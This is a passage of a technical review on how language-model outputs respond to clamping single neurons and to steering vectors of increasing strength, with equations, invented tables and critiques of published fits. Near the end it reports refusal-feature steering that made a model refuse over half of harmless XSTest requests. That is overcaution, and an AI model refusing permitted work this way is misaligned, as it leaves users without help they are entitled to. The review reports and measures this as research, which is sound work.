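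*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) avoids the problem by intervening after the multiplication. It defines a neuron as the gated product, $\mathrm{Swish}(g)\,q$, so fixing the neuron's value always adds the same multiple of $\mathbf{w}$. Clamping this product at 10 is a different intervention from Davies's clamp at 10, even on the same neuron and prompt.

### Why the California curve might run backwards

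What follows is inference from the architecture and from studies of other neurons. The California neuron is in the last layer, so there are few ways for its curve to reverse. Leaving the final normalisation aside, each logit changes with the clamp value $c$ at the constant rate of the simple last-layer formula, multiplied by the gate's output:

$$\frac{dz_t}{dc} = \mathrm{Swish}(g)\;(\mathbf{u}_t\cdot\mathbf{w})$$

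where $\mathbf{u}_t$ is the token's vector in the LM-head. For "California" to gain probability as $c$ falls, its rate has to be below the average rate of the tokens competing with it. That happens if the gate's output is positive and the output weights point away from "California", or if the gate's output is negative and the output weights point towards it.

We can't tell from the name "California neuron" which of these holds, because the name is based on the neuron's reading weights. Output weights can resemble the reading weights, oppose them or have little to do with them. A positive clamp also has no natural meaning. As Gerstner and Schütze note, reversing the signs of both the up-projection weights and the output weights gives a neuron that behaves identically, yet its clamp curve would be a mirror image of the original. We still need to explain why a neuron that reads for "California"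 in one direction writes against it.

Neurons that suppress the tokens that activate them are common. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) examined models from Meta's OPT family with between 125 million and 66 billion weights. It found 5,351 token detectors in the largest model, which are neurons that switch on for one to five particular tokens and almost nothing else. Projecting each detector's output weights onto the vocabulary showed that over 80% of the detectors suppress the tokens that activate them. For example, one in layer 10 responds to various spellings of "school", promotes "girl", "boy" and "district", and suppresses "school". These neurons have no gate, so the suppression comes entirely from their output weights.

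Voita and colleagues didn't change any activations. Their result is about the direction in which the neurons write, and the detectors are in the first half of the network, so many later layers can alter the outcome. Their explanation also doesn't carry over directly to California. After the model reads "school", it usually needs to predict some other word, so removing traces of the current token is useful, but a last-layer neuron works on a prediction that is almost finished.

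*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), the closer comparison for late layers, sorts neurons by their effect on the vocabulary. Prediction neurons make a related set of tokens more likely, such as years between 1700 and 2050, and suppression neurons make such a set less likely. In five GPT-2 Medium models trained from different random seeds, prediction neurons became increasingly common after the midpoint of the network, until the very end, where suppression neurons outnumbered them. Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters showed largely the same pattern. Suppression neurons were far more active when the next token did belong to the set they suppress. The paper suggests that they respond when such a token is plausible but uncertain, and that they help keep the model from being overconfident.

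Gated models show a similar tendency. Gerstner and Schütze measured the angle between each neuron's up-projection weights and its output weights in 12 models, including Llama 3.1 8B. In all 12, the median neuron writes roughly along the direction it reads in the early and middle layers, and somewhat against it in the last layers. This means that more than half of the last-layer neurons write against the direction they read, though any particular neuron may not. A last-layer neuron that reads "California" and writes against it would therefore not be unusual.

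If that is what neuron 313 does, it would normally make "California" slightly less likely when the model is already inclined to predict it. Clamping the neuron to strongly negative values, far outside its usual range, would instead make "California" more likely.

The gate could also be responsible, because small negative gate values affect predictions. One last-layer neuron in OLMo-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, generally writes against "again". After "once", where "again" is a plausible next word, its gate is slightly negative, which flips the sign of its output, so the neuron supports "again". *Closed Gates Leak* (2026) cites later work by Gerstner and colleagues in which neurons that write against what they read had strong effects when their gate values were negative.

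This is the less likely explanation for California. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that negative gate values are uncommon in most neurons. Also, Swish never goes below about −0.28, so a negative gate passes on at most 28% of the clamp, whereas an open gate can pass on several times its value. The very steep California curve therefore fits an open gate better. However, large output weights could also produce a steep curve with a small gate value, and the six layers after the dog neuron may partly explain its shallower curve.

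It would be easy to check whether a negative gate or the output weights caused the reversal. One run of the model on Davies's prompt gives the gate value, and the output weights can be read directly. Repeating the sweep on other prompts would also help. If a negative gate caused the reversal, the curve should run in the opposite direction on prompts where the gate is positive. If the output weights caused it, "California" should keep rising at negative values wherever the gate is open.

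### Switching neurons off: the knowledge-neuron experiments

Before Davies, most single-neuron experiments with language models set the neuron to only one value, zero. The best-known line of work began in 2022, when Dai and colleagues proposed that a model stores each fact, such as the capital of a country, in a few MLP "knowledge neurons". When they set those neurons to zero, the probability of the correct answer fell.

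Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, tested the idea on grammar, where one of two answers is clearly right. They started with BERT, an older Google model that fills in a missing word using the text on both sides, so its predictions aren't next-token predictions. Their main test used 1,000 pairs of sentences such as "Carl cures those horses" and "Carl cures that horses". To find the neurons that mattered, they scaled each one from zero up to its natural value and added up how strongly the probability of the correct word responded along the way. Two neurons stood out, one for singular words ("this", "that") and one for plural words ("these", "those").

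Setting the plural neuron to zero lowered the probability of every plural word tested, including "several" and "both", and raised the probability of most singular ones. It also lowered the probability of "scattered", which isn't grammatically plural but appears more often with plural nouns. Setting the singular neuron to zero had a similar but weaker effect in the opposite direction.

These probability changes seldom altered which word BERT rated more likely. In the main test, BERT gave the grammatical word the higher probability in 100% of pairs before the intervention and 94.8% after it. In three variants of the test, this share fell by 2.0 to 2.7 percentage points. Niu and colleagues concluded that the intervention affects the probabilities, but usually too little to overturn what they call the categorical prediction. They also cite an earlier evaluation of the method on facts, where it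 produced the intended new answer in 1.66% to 47.86% of cases, depending on the model and the set of facts.

Part of the contrast comes from the measure of probability change, which divides the change by the smaller of the two probabilities. A fall from 40% to 20% counts as −1, and so does a fall from 0.4% to 0.2%. Neither fall necessarily changes which word is most likely. The test also made only one change per prompt, moving the neuron from its natural value to zero. A strongly negative value might have changed the top word far more often, so the 5.2% figure applies only to removing the neuron's normal contribution.

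Niu and colleagues studied next-token predictions of verbs in GPT-2 and LLaMA-2 7B. Setting GPT-2's singular neurons to zero lowered the probability of singular verbs and left plural verbs essentially unchanged, and the plural neurons had a stronger effect on plural verbs. The effects were weaker in LLaMA-2, which the researchers attribute to each neuron mattering less in a larger model.

That may be right, but in the basic verb test they also switched off more neurons in GPT-2 (five singular and ten plural) than in LLaMA-2 (one singular and three plural). Switching off fewer neurons would probably have a smaller effect even if every neuron in the two models mattered equally. To isolate the effect of model size, one would have to switch off the same number of neurons in each model, or neurons that make up the same share of the total contribution.

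### Backup neurons, and neurons without backup

More recent work supports the idea that several neurons contribute to a prediction. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) looked for small groups of neurons that work together and found a group of six that matters when the text so far ends in "an". On 8,000 such prompts, the model's top prediction had an average probability of 0.57. Removing all six neurons changed that probability by 0.42 on average, while removing any one of them had almost no effect.

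The same experiment shows that a few neurons can be enough to sustain a prediction. When the researchers removed nearly all of the 86,016 MLP neurons in the six layers involved, keeping only the group and four others that are always active, the probability of the first choice changed by only 0.08 on average. The small effect of removing one neuron therefore doesn't mean that it contributed little, since the other five appear able to sustain the prediction without it.

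With redundancy like this, removing one neuron has hardly any effect, but removing several has a large one. The effect also varies between prompts, which the average does not show. Some prompts were largely unaffected even when all six neurons were removed.

Small groups of neurons can also suppress a word. After "we could conceivably give", the model gave "fractions" a probability of 0.21. Removing two neurons in layer 29 raised that probability to 0.74, an increase of about 2.4 in log-odds. The intervention stayed within the neurons' ordinary range, and it is a next-token example of what the California neuron may do in normal use.

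The opposite extreme is a neuron with no backup. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) studied a transformer trained to solve number puzzles, in which final-layer neurons commit the model to filling a particular cell. The researchers chose 1,000 boards on which two cells each had only one possible digit, so the model divided its probability about evenly between two correct moves. They replaced the activation of the neuron or neurons for one cell with an average value. The logit of that move fell by 11.4 on average and its probability by 0.59, while the logit of the other move rose by 0.66. From even odds, a fall of 11.4 leaves a probability of about 1 in 90,000. An ordinary ablation can therefore reduce a token's probability to almost zero if nothing else in the network supports it. However, a puzzle model has a far narrower task than a language model, and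 neurons with such clearly separate roles may not be typical.

When an intervention suppresses a token, it also matters which tokens gain the lost probability. *GKnow* reports that ablating gender-linked neurons in Llama and OLMo models lowered the probability of personal pronouns, as expected, but raised the probability of unexpected kinds of words, such as verbs. The ablation seems to have damaged the sentence's grammar as well as changing its gender. A graph of "he" or "she" alone would show only the decline in pronouns. Ablating random neurons had no statistically significant effect, so the changes weren't just the result of disturbing the network.

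### Why there are so few sweeps

All of these experiments use only one or a few replacement values, so none traces a curve. Published sweeps of a single neuron's value are rare, and Davies's two sweeps are among the few that follow the probability of a named token. Even detailed recent studies test only a few values. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* replaces activations with zero, an average, or a value taken from another prompt, in four models with between 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) uses only zero. Researchers who want to know which neurons a prediction depends on have little need for a sweep, since one comparison per neuron is enough and sweeping thousands of neurons would take far more computation.

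Some graphs that look like single-unit sweeps actually show how a unit responds to an intervention upstream of it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) plots the activation of one learned feature against the strength of a steering vector applied upstream. The activation peaks around the middle of the range and falls off on both sides. Because the experiment varies the steering strength and only measures the feature, the graph doesn't show what would happen to the output if the feature itself were held at each of those values. It does show that a unit's natural activation needn't rise steadily with the strength of an intervention elsewhere.

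*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* reports an earlier sweep that fixed an entropy neuron at a series of values. For comparison, it did the same to 20 random neurons from the last two layers, excluding those with unusually large weights or unusually small effects on the logits. This comparison shows how much of the change in the output was specific to the entropy neuron and how much would come from pushing any neuron that far. A similar test would be worth running for the dog neuron, by holding 20 other neurons in layer 26 at 500 and measuring how the prediction of "dog" changes.

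Numerical precision would limit a finer sweep near a neuron's natural value. Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* found that exact ties between two logits were frequent in this format, and didn't count them as changes of answer. At the rough slope of 0.0075 per unit estimated above, a logit of 20 stored in bfloat16 would stay the same for about 17 units of the clamp and then jump by 0.125. Even a smooth response would appear to change in steps, so a search for thresholds at small doses would require computing the logits in a more precise format.

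## What happens as a steering vector is made stronger?

Dose-response curves are much more common for steering vectors than for single neurons, because anyone who steers a model has to pick a strength large enough to visibly change the text but not so large that it ruins it. Taimeskhanov and colleagues (ICML 2026) worked out how a vector's effects should change with its strength in a simplified model, then tested the predictions on eleven real models. They measured the probability of single tokens, the total probability of all the tokens that express a concept, and the model's average prediction error. These three measures change in quite different ways as the vector gets stronger.

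### A model simple enough to solve

The simplified model stores one vector $\mathbf{h}_j$ for each context $j$ in its training data and multiplies that vector by a matrix $\mathbf{W}$ to get the logits. It has no attention, MLPs or normalisation. Training can set the stored vectors to whatever values give the best predictions. The justification is that a large language model is flexible enough to represent a context in almost any way that helps it predict, so how it computes the representation may not matter much.

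The training data are artificial too. Each token belongs to exactly one concept, and all tokens in a context share the same concept. A token $z$ follows contexts of its own concept with probability $a_z$ and all other contexts with a smaller probability $b_z$. The researchers also assume the model learned these probabilities perfectly. When they trained such a model, its loss was about 1.3318, against a theoretical minimum of 1.3317, so the assumption is safe for data this simple. They acknowledge that real contexts mix concepts and that abstract concepts rarely correspond to a fixed list of tokens.

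The steering vector is a difference of means. The researchers take $q$ contexts that express the target concept (the set $P$) and $q$ contexts that don't (the set $N$), and subtract one average from the other:

$$\mathbf{v} = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{i\in P}\mathbf{h}_i - \frac{1}{q}\sum_{i\in N}\mathbf{h}_i$$

The negative set can be a random collection, or it can express the opposite concept, which makes the vector contrastive. Adding $\alpha\mathbf{v}$ to the vector of a context $c$ then changes the next-token distribution to

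$$p_\alpha(z) = \frac{p(z\mid c)\,e^{\alpha M(z)}}{\sum_{z'} p(z'\mid c)\,e^{\alpha M(z')}}, \qquad M(z) = \frac{1}{q}\log\frac{\prod_{i\in P}p(z\mid c_i)}{\prod_{i\in N}p(z\mid c_i)}$$

This is the same reweighting as for a clamped unit in the last layer, with $M(z)$ in place of the rate $s_t$. $M(z)$ is the token's average log-probability in the positive contexts minus its average log-probability in the negative ones. The paper calls this a log-odds, but it compares one token in two kinds of context, whereas the log-odds elsewhere in this discussion compare two tokens in the same context. $M(z)$ equals $\log(a_z/b_z)$, which is always positive, for target tokens and is zero or negative for all others.

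### Why most tokens rise and then fall

Take a vocabulary of six tokens and steer a context about drinks towards animals, using a vector whose negative contexts are all about drinks (the probabilities are invented):

| Token | $M(z)$ | Dose 0 | Dose 0.5 | Dose 1 | Dose 2 | Dose 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "cat" | 2.71 | 2% | 12% | 30% | 58% | 95% |
| "dog" | 1.83 | 8% | 31% | 50% | 40% | 5% |
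| "red" | 0 | 5% | 7.7% | 5% | 0.6% | <0.001% |
| "blue" | 0 | 5% | 7.7% | 5% | 0.6% | <0.001% |
| "tea" | −1.61 | 30% | 21% | 6% | 0.2% | <0.001% |
| "coffee" | −2.53 | 50% | 22% | 4% | 0.04% | <0.001% |
| All animals | | 10% | 42% | 80% | 98.5% | >99.99% |
| All colours | | 10% | 15% | 10% | 1.3% | <0.001% |

At dose 1, the model gives exactly the same distribution as it does after a context about animals. The vector is the difference between the two kinds of context, so adding it once turns one into the other. Larger doses exaggerate that difference until the distribution matches that of no context in the training data.

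The vector promotes the target token "dog", but the token's probability peaks at about 51% near dose 1.2 and then falls. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that this is normal, because the reweighting produces the same rise and fall as a clamped unit does. Only the tokens with the highest and lowest $M(z)$ have no peak. "Dog" begins to fall when the probability-weighted mean of $M$, which increases with the dose, passes 1.83. At that point "cat" has more than a third of the probability and the drinks have only about 5%.

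By the same argument, all off-target tokens peak before any target token. Their $M(z)$ is zero or less, so the rising mean reaches them first. In the table, "red" peaks near dose 0.5, well before "dog". An off-target token can also peak at a negative dose. "Tea" peaks at about −0.03, so it falls at every positive dose.

Where a token's probability peaks also depends on the prompt. If the context is already about animals, the model starts where a dose of 1 would bring it from the drinks context, so "dog" peaks near dose 0.2 instead of 1.2. A dose of 1 therefore raises the probability of "dog" on the drinks prompt and lowers it on the animal prompt. The researchers conclude that users should adapt the strength to the prompt. They also suggest a "sweet spot", a range of doses in which the model favours target tokens but hasn't yet put nearly all the probability on a few of them.

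### The total probability of a concept

Although "dog" falls after its peak, the total for animals keeps rising. Let $F$ be the total probability of a concept's tokens. Its log-odds against all other tokens change at the rate

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\log\frac{F}{1-F} = \mu_{\text{in}}(\alpha) - \mu_{\text{out}}(\alpha)$$

where $\mu_{\text{in}}$ is the mean of $M$ among the concept's own tokens and $\mu_{\text{out}}$ is the mean among the rest, both weighted by the current probabilities. For the target concept the first mean is positive and the second is zero or negative, so the total rises at every dose. If the gap between the means stayed constant, the total would follow an exact sigmoid, the standard S-curve. The gap usually changes somewhat with the dose, which stretches or compresses parts of the curve.

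The paper writes this result as a tanh function, another form of the S-curve. That form alone constrains very little, since any probability between 0 and 1 is a sigmoid of its own log-odds. It matters more that the gap can never exceed the difference between the highest and lowest values of $M$, which limits how fast the log-odds of the target concept can change. In the example, they go from −2.2 at dose 0 to 1.4 at dose 1 and 4.2 at dose 2. The model has no dose at which the concept suddenly appears, although the jump from 10% to 80% between doses 0 and 1 might look like a threshold on a probability graph with widely spaced doses.

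Off-target concepts can behave in more than one way. If none of a concept's tokens has a higher $M(z)$ than any token outside it, the total never rises as the dose grows. The drinks in the example follow this pattern. The colours contain neither the highest nor the lowest value of $M$, and here the paper contradicts itself. According to its prose, the probability of such a concept "converges back to its unsteered value". The theorem gives a different limit. In terms of the concept's total probability $F$, it amounts to

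$$F(\alpha)-F(0)\;\to\;-F(0) \quad \text{as } \alpha\to\pm\infty$$

so the total itself must approach zero. The proof confirms this, because it derives the limit by showing that the total vanishes in both directions. The formula is therefore right and the prose is a slip. In the table, the colours do return to their unsteered 10% at dose 1, but only on the way down.

The probability falls to zero here only because there is no normalisation. In a real transformer, it levels off above zero (Proposition 4.1 of the same paper).

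According to Taimeskhanov and colleagues, an earlier analysis by Park and colleagues (2024) concluded instead that steering raises the probability of the target concept and leaves off-target concepts constant. They attribute the disagreement partly to Park and colleagues' stronger assumptions that the directions of different concepts are at right angles and that the steering vector is exactly the target concept's true direction. In practice, they expect an unrelated concept to stay roughly constant and one whose representation overlaps with the target's to change. They add that sampling may have hidden some changes in Park and colleagues' results.

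The definition of "constant" may matter more than either explanation. Probabilities sum to 1, so if the target concept gains, the others can't all keep the same share, but the proportions among tokens within each concept can stay the same. In the example, "red" and "blue" remain equal at every dose while their combined probability falls from 10% to less than 0.001%. A measure that compared only those two tokens would show no effect of steering. Both analyses could therefore be correct if one describes the ratio between tokens within a concept and the other describes the concept's total probability.

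### The cost in prediction error

Cross-entropy is the average of $-\log p$ over the tokens that actually came next, so a higher value means worse predictions. For small doses, Taimeskhanov and colleagues derive

$$\Delta\mathrm{CE}(\alpha) \approx \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\sum_j \pi_j\,\mathrm{Var}_j(M)$$

where $\pi_j$ is the share of context $j$ in the data and $\mathrm{Var}_j(M)$ is the variance of $M$ under the model's unsteered predictions for that context. Doubling a small dose therefore quadruples the damage. For the drinks context above, the variance is about 2, so the formula gives an increase of 0.01 at dose 0.1 and 0.04 at dose 0.2. By dose 1 it is no longer accurate. It predicts an increase of 1.0, and the exact figure is 1.5.

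The formula has no term proportional to $\alpha$ because the perfectly trained model is at the minimum of its loss, where a small step in any direction raises the loss very little. The paper's conclusion that steering "necessarily degrades global performance" follows for a model that has learned its data perfectly. A real model is never exactly at the minimum for every kind of text, so weak steering could slightly improve its predictions on some kinds.

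The simplified model is again inaccurate at large doses. Its cross-entropy keeps growing roughly in proportion to the dose, because the probabilities of most tokens keep shrinking towards zero. In a transformer, the cross-entropy should level off because the output distribution approaches a limit.

### Tests on eleven models and twelve concepts

The researchers tested models ranging from a one-layer GPT with nine million weights, which they trained themselves, to a version of Qwen 3 with eight billion. The others included members of the GPT-2, Gemma 3, Llama 2 and Mistral families. The twelve concepts were mostly character traits, such as joy, evil and lying, along with a few topics, such as math and medicine. Gemma 3 12B wrote 500 texts expressing each concept. The negative set was either 500 texts on the opposite concept or 500 texts that the model under study had produced from an empty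 prompt. The researchers averaged the residual stream over each text, took the difference between the two sets' means, and added this steering vector at every position of a new prompt.

On individual prompts, the probability of most tracked tokens rose to a peak and then fell as the vector was made stronger, while that of a few kept rising, as the theory predicts. The pattern also appeared with steering on only the last token, with a rescaled vector, or with 10 texts on each side instead of 500. At a strength of 200, the most probable tokens usually fitted the concept. They included "happiness" and "ecstatic" for joy, and "algebra" and "Pythagorean" for math.

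These plots test only part of the theorem. Each shows the eight tokens with the highest probability at a strength of 200, which leaves out every token that had faded by then. The plots are good evidence that tokens the vector promotes rise and fall in probability, but little evidence on whether off-target tokens peak earlier. The researchers did find the same rise and fall for off-target tokens when they steered in the negative direction.

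$M(z)$ also did not reliably predict which tokens would dominate at large strengths. These tokens had extreme values of $M$ when the researchers steered at the last layer, but generally not when they steered at intermediate layers. This makes sense because the derivation assumes a linear response, and later layers can make it nonlinear. The theory therefore predicts the shape of the curves better than it predicts which tokens will dominate. Steering at early layers gave the weakest results, and the peaks often belonged to tokens unrelated to the concept.

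The researchers measured the presence of a concept in generated text rather than in probabilities. They sampled 32 continuations of each of 12 prompts at every strength, and Gemma 3 12B judged whether each continuation expressed the concept. A continuation counted if it contained a single related word, even in a sentence that made no sense. The averages were mostly sigmoidal as a function of strength. Because each average pools 12 prompts, individual prompts could still have changed abruptly.

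In the additional tests, the researchers describe the sigmoid prediction as "more often true than false". Concepts that seem harder to pin down, such as lying, gave less regular curves than joy did. Steering at early layers was erratic, and Llama 2 was less consistent than the other models. For some layers and concepts, a hyphen or full stop was the most probable token over part of the range of steering strengths, so the text degenerated and no longer expressed the concept.

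One irregular curve came from a measurement error. When the researchers steered Gemma 3 1B towards evil, the score rose, dipped and rose again. At the lower strengths, the model wrote words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judge counted as evil. Most of the early rise disappeared after the researchers gave the judge examples of related words that shouldn't count. Three judges trained to follow instructions gave similar curves, but a small base model used as a judge gave unreliable ones.

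The results matched the cross-entropy predictions most closely. In all the models, cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text followed a U-shape around zero steering strength and levelled off at large strengths in both directions. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gives 25%, fell as the researchers steered more strongly towards evil.

### Separating preference from coherence

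A judge who looks for related words can't tell a sentence about joy from a heap of joyful words. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, address this by measuring two quantities on the same pair of prepared answers. For a request to review a restaurant, one answer might praise the food ($A_p$) and the other criticise it ($A_n$). Preference is the log-odds between the two answers:

$$\text{preference} = \log\frac{P(A_p)}{P(A_n)}$$

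Utility is the log-odds of getting either of them, as opposed to anything else:

$$\text{utility} = \log\frac{P(A_p)+P(A_n)}{1-P(A_p)-P(A_n)}$$

The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so preference and utility both describe whole answers rather than a single next token. If steering makes the model produce incoherent text, both answers become improbable and utility falls, but preference can remain high.

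Utility is a narrow measure of coherence, though. A fall in utility shows that probability has moved away from the two prepared answers, but not whether it has moved to gibberish or to a fluent, relevant review in different words.

Xu and colleagues intervened at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-IT and layer 14 of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. Their prompts came from a test of psychopathic tendencies, a set about power-seeking, and ten concepts from *AxBench*. They scaled both steering vectors and small changes to the models' weights up and down. The weight changes included LoRA, a common retraining method that takes little compute. All of these interventions gave similar curves.

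At small strengths, preference changed almost linearly, in agreement with earlier work by Bigelow and colleagues (2025). At larger strengths, the curve bent through a transitional region and then flattened. Utility was highest near zero strength, then fell and levelled off on both sides. In some cases it rose slightly at first, which fits the earlier point that a real model isn't at the exact minimum of its loss. On the log-odds scale, preference therefore has no threshold, because it starts to change at the smallest strengths.

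### How much does a good fit show?

Xu and colleagues explain the bend with a hypothesis about the activation manifold, the limited region of internal states that a model reaches on ordinary inputs. A small dose keeps the state close to this region. A large one pushes it outside, where later layers can no longer process it reliably. With $m$ as the steering strength, their equation for preference is

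$$\log\frac{P(A_p)}{P(A_n)} = (k\,m+\beta)\,D(m) + b, \qquad D(m) = \left(1+\frac{(m-m_\pm)^2}{L_\pm}\right)^{-p_\pm}$$

Here $k$ is the slope, and $\beta$ and $b$ set the starting level. $D$ is the decay factor, which shrinks as the state moves away from the manifold. Positive and negative steering have separate values for the strength at which $D$ is largest ($m_\pm$), its width ($L_\pm$) and its rate of decay ($p_\pm$). The equation for utility is the same except that it omits the $k\,m$ term.

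The fits are close. $R^2$, the share of variation that a formula accounts for, was above 0.95 for preference in most settings, with a low of 0.83, and at least 0.96 for utility. But the preference equation has nine adjustable parameters, with three for the line and three on each side for the decay. Eight remain free if the two halves have to meet at zero. The measured curves are smooth, with one main bend on each side, and many formulas with that many free parameters would fit them well. A high $R^2$ is therefore weak evidence for the manifold explanation.

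As a harder test, Xu and colleagues fitted the parameters on training examples and used the curves to predict the test examples. For steering vectors, the $R^2$ for preference, averaged over the three datasets, dropped from about 0.97 to between 0.53 and 0.88. For direct changes to the weights, three of the four averages were negative, so the curve predicted worse than a flat line at the mean of the data. The worst single value was −12.03. The curves predicted utility better, with average $R^2$ values of 0.78 to 0.99 for steering vectors.

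The paper concludes that the curves generalise well overall. This is fair for utility under vector steering but overstated for preference. Some of the loss of fit may be noise, since the *AxBench* test had only eight examples per concept. However, when the researchers refitted the equation to the test data, $R^2$ was again above 0.95 in most cases. The general shape of the curves therefore carries over to new prompts, but the fitted parameters often don't.

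There is also a simpler explanation for the shape. Xu and colleagues leave layer normalisation out of their analysis to keep it manageable. For a vector added just before the final normalisation, the earlier formula for the log-odds of two tokens, $(A+B\,m)/\rho(m)$, applies. If the vector is at right angles to the residual stream and $\rho$ starts at 1, it becomes

$$(A+B\,m)\left(1+\frac{m^2}{L}\right)^{-1/2}$$

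which is Xu and colleagues' equation with $p_\pm = \tfrac12$ and with $m_\pm$ and $b$ equal to zero. The earlier three-token example with normalisation followed exactly this curve, with $L = 25$. Normalisation alone can therefore produce a linear, a transitional and a flat region, even when no later layer fails to process the steered state.

Two checks could help to separate the explanations. The first is the fitted decay rate $p$. If $p = \tfrac12$, the curve levels off at a new value, but if $p$ is larger, preference eventually falls back towards $b$, which normalisation alone would not cause. The second is to repeat the sweep in the GPT-2 models that Baroni and colleagues retrained without LayerNorm. If the flat region remained, normalisation could not be its cause.

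### When a stronger dose gives a weaker effect

Many steering effects seem to reverse when the vector is made very strong, and the reversal can appear on one measure but not another. In the simplified model, the probability of "dog" falls while the total probability of animal words rises. In the punctuation cases, the concept disappears from the text because a hyphen or a full stop has become the most probable token.

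At the extreme, the theory predicts incoherent output because the next-token distribution no longer depends on the text so far. If the vector is also present at every newly generated position, greedy decoding repeats the same token endlessly, while random sampling draws words from a fixed list in no particular order. A judge who accepts any related word might still find the concept in every such text, so the concept score could stay at its maximum long after the output had become useless, though it would fall sharply under a stricter judge.

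For this reason, Taimeskhanov and colleagues recommend choosing a strength in two steps. The user first finds the largest strength at which the output does not clearly break down. Below that strength, they pick the one that brings out the concept most while keeping the rise in cross-entropy within a set limit.

The balance between concept and coherence also depends on how researchers construct the vector. Xu and colleagues trained vectors to increase preference while keeping both prepared answers probable. On Gemma, these vectors scored 1.65 out of 2 on *AxBench*'s combined measure of concept, instruction-following and fluency. The best of the other trained vectors scored 1.56, and a plain difference of means scored 1.06.

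Steering often targets refusal, where a reversal is especially easy to misread. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for a feature linked to refusal in each of two Qwen3 models and added its direction to the residual stream at every token except the first. They counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a listed phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". On XSTest, a set of harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them, steering the 4B model raised refusals of harmful requests from 69% to 95% and of harmless ones from 3% to 52%.

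As a control, He and colleagues steered with a random feature. Refusals of harmful requests in the 4B model then fell from 69% to 2% on XSTest and from 76% to 1% on a second dataset. They take this as a sign that a random feature disrupts the model's behaviour indiscriminately. The count of refusal phrases can't show whether the model complied with the requests or wrote text too garbled to contain an apology. The same ambiguity would arise if the refusal feature itself were tested at increasing strengths. Once the text broke down, the count would fall to zero, even if the vector was still raising the probability of "sorry" relative to the words that begin a helpful answer.

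## When does a small increase in dose cause a sudden change?

Most of the steering curves so far have been smooth, yet a steered model's text can change abruptly. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) reports that low strengths hardly affected a model's responses, while high strengths made them nonsensical or repetitive. One possible reason is that the probability curve is smooth but steep. Another is that later layers cancel out a small intervention but not a larger one. The decoding rule can also be responsible if it always picks the most probable token, even when that token is only slightly more probable than the next.

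### A steep curve without a threshold

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) tests how steering combines with examples in the prompt. The researchers asked models yes/no questions of the form "Is the following statement something you would say?" Each of their five main datasets has 1,000 questions about one persona, such as a narcissist or someone who believes life has no meaning. The persona would answer "Yes" to half the questions and "No" to the rest. The researchers recorded $p$, the next-token probability of the persona's answer.

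They pushed the model towards the persona in two ways. The prompt contained $N$ earlier questions with the persona's answers, where $N$ ran from 0 to 128, and a difference-of-means vector with strength $m$ steered the residual stream at layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their equation for the result is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

The constant $b$ sets the starting level, $a$ sets the effect of steering, and $\gamma$ sets the effect of examples. The exponent $\alpha$, which is not a steering strength here, makes each further example count for less. Bigelow and colleagues interpret the equation in Bayesian terms, with steering changing the model's prior belief in the persona and the examples supplying evidence for it.

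With invented values of $a=2$, $b=-6$, $\gamma=1$ and $\alpha=0.5$, the equation gives these probabilities:

| Strength $m$ | No examples | 16 examples | 36 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 12% | 50% |
| 1 | 1.8% | 50% | 88% |
| 2 | 12% | 88% | 98% |
| 3 | 50% | 98% | 99.8% |

The log-odds in each row are 2 higher than in the row above. Going from a strength of 0 to 1 seems to do almost nothing without examples, but with 16 examples it raises the probability by 38 percentage points. The equation has no threshold at any strength, and the probability can never rise faster than $a/4$ per unit of $m$, which here is 50 percentage points.

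The equation also gives the number of examples at which the persona's answer becomes the more probable one:

$$N^*(m) = \left[-\frac{a\,m+b}{\gamma}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

In the invented case, this crossover comes at 36 examples without steering, at 16 with a steering strength of 1, and at 4 with a strength of 2. Bigelow and colleagues call the areas on either side "phases", but the boundary is only where the log-odds cross zero. With 16 examples, raising the steering strength from 0.9 to 1.1 increases the probability from 45% to 55%.

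To test the equation, Bigelow and colleagues fitted its four parameters to 725 average probabilities for each persona and model, one for each combination of 29 strengths and 25 numbers of examples. They left out about three neighbouring strengths at a time and predicted the missing values. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average correlation between predicted and measured probabilities was 0.98, and the correlation between predicted and actual crossover points was 0.97. The average correlation for probabilities was also 0.98 for the 70-billion-weight version of the model. The crossover correlation was lower for Qwen-2.5-7B, at 0.91. For traits that the models already tended to show, such as an interest in science, the overall correlation was 0.87.

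These results are much better evidence for the equation than a close fit with nine parameters to a single curve would be. The 0.98 is still generous, because many values are easy to predict. With many examples, the probability is near 1 at almost every strength, and most of the strengths left out of the fit lay between strengths that were included. The crossover test is more demanding because it concerns the steepest part of the curve.

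The equation also described the three "dark triad" personas (psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism) only for strengths between −3 and 3, and the two personas related to moral nihilism only between −1.5 and 1.5. Outside these ranges, the probability drifted back to 50%, even with many examples in the prompt. This may be the same flattening that Xu and colleagues found at large strengths.

A result of 50% can occur even when the model gives one answer a much higher probability than the other. Suppose that strong steering makes the prediction independent of the question, so that the model always gives "Yes" a probability of 90% and "No" 10%. If "Yes" fits the persona on half of the questions and "No" fits it on the rest, the answer that fits the persona gets 90% on one half and 10% on the other, which averages to 50%. Separate averages for the two halves would show whether this happened.

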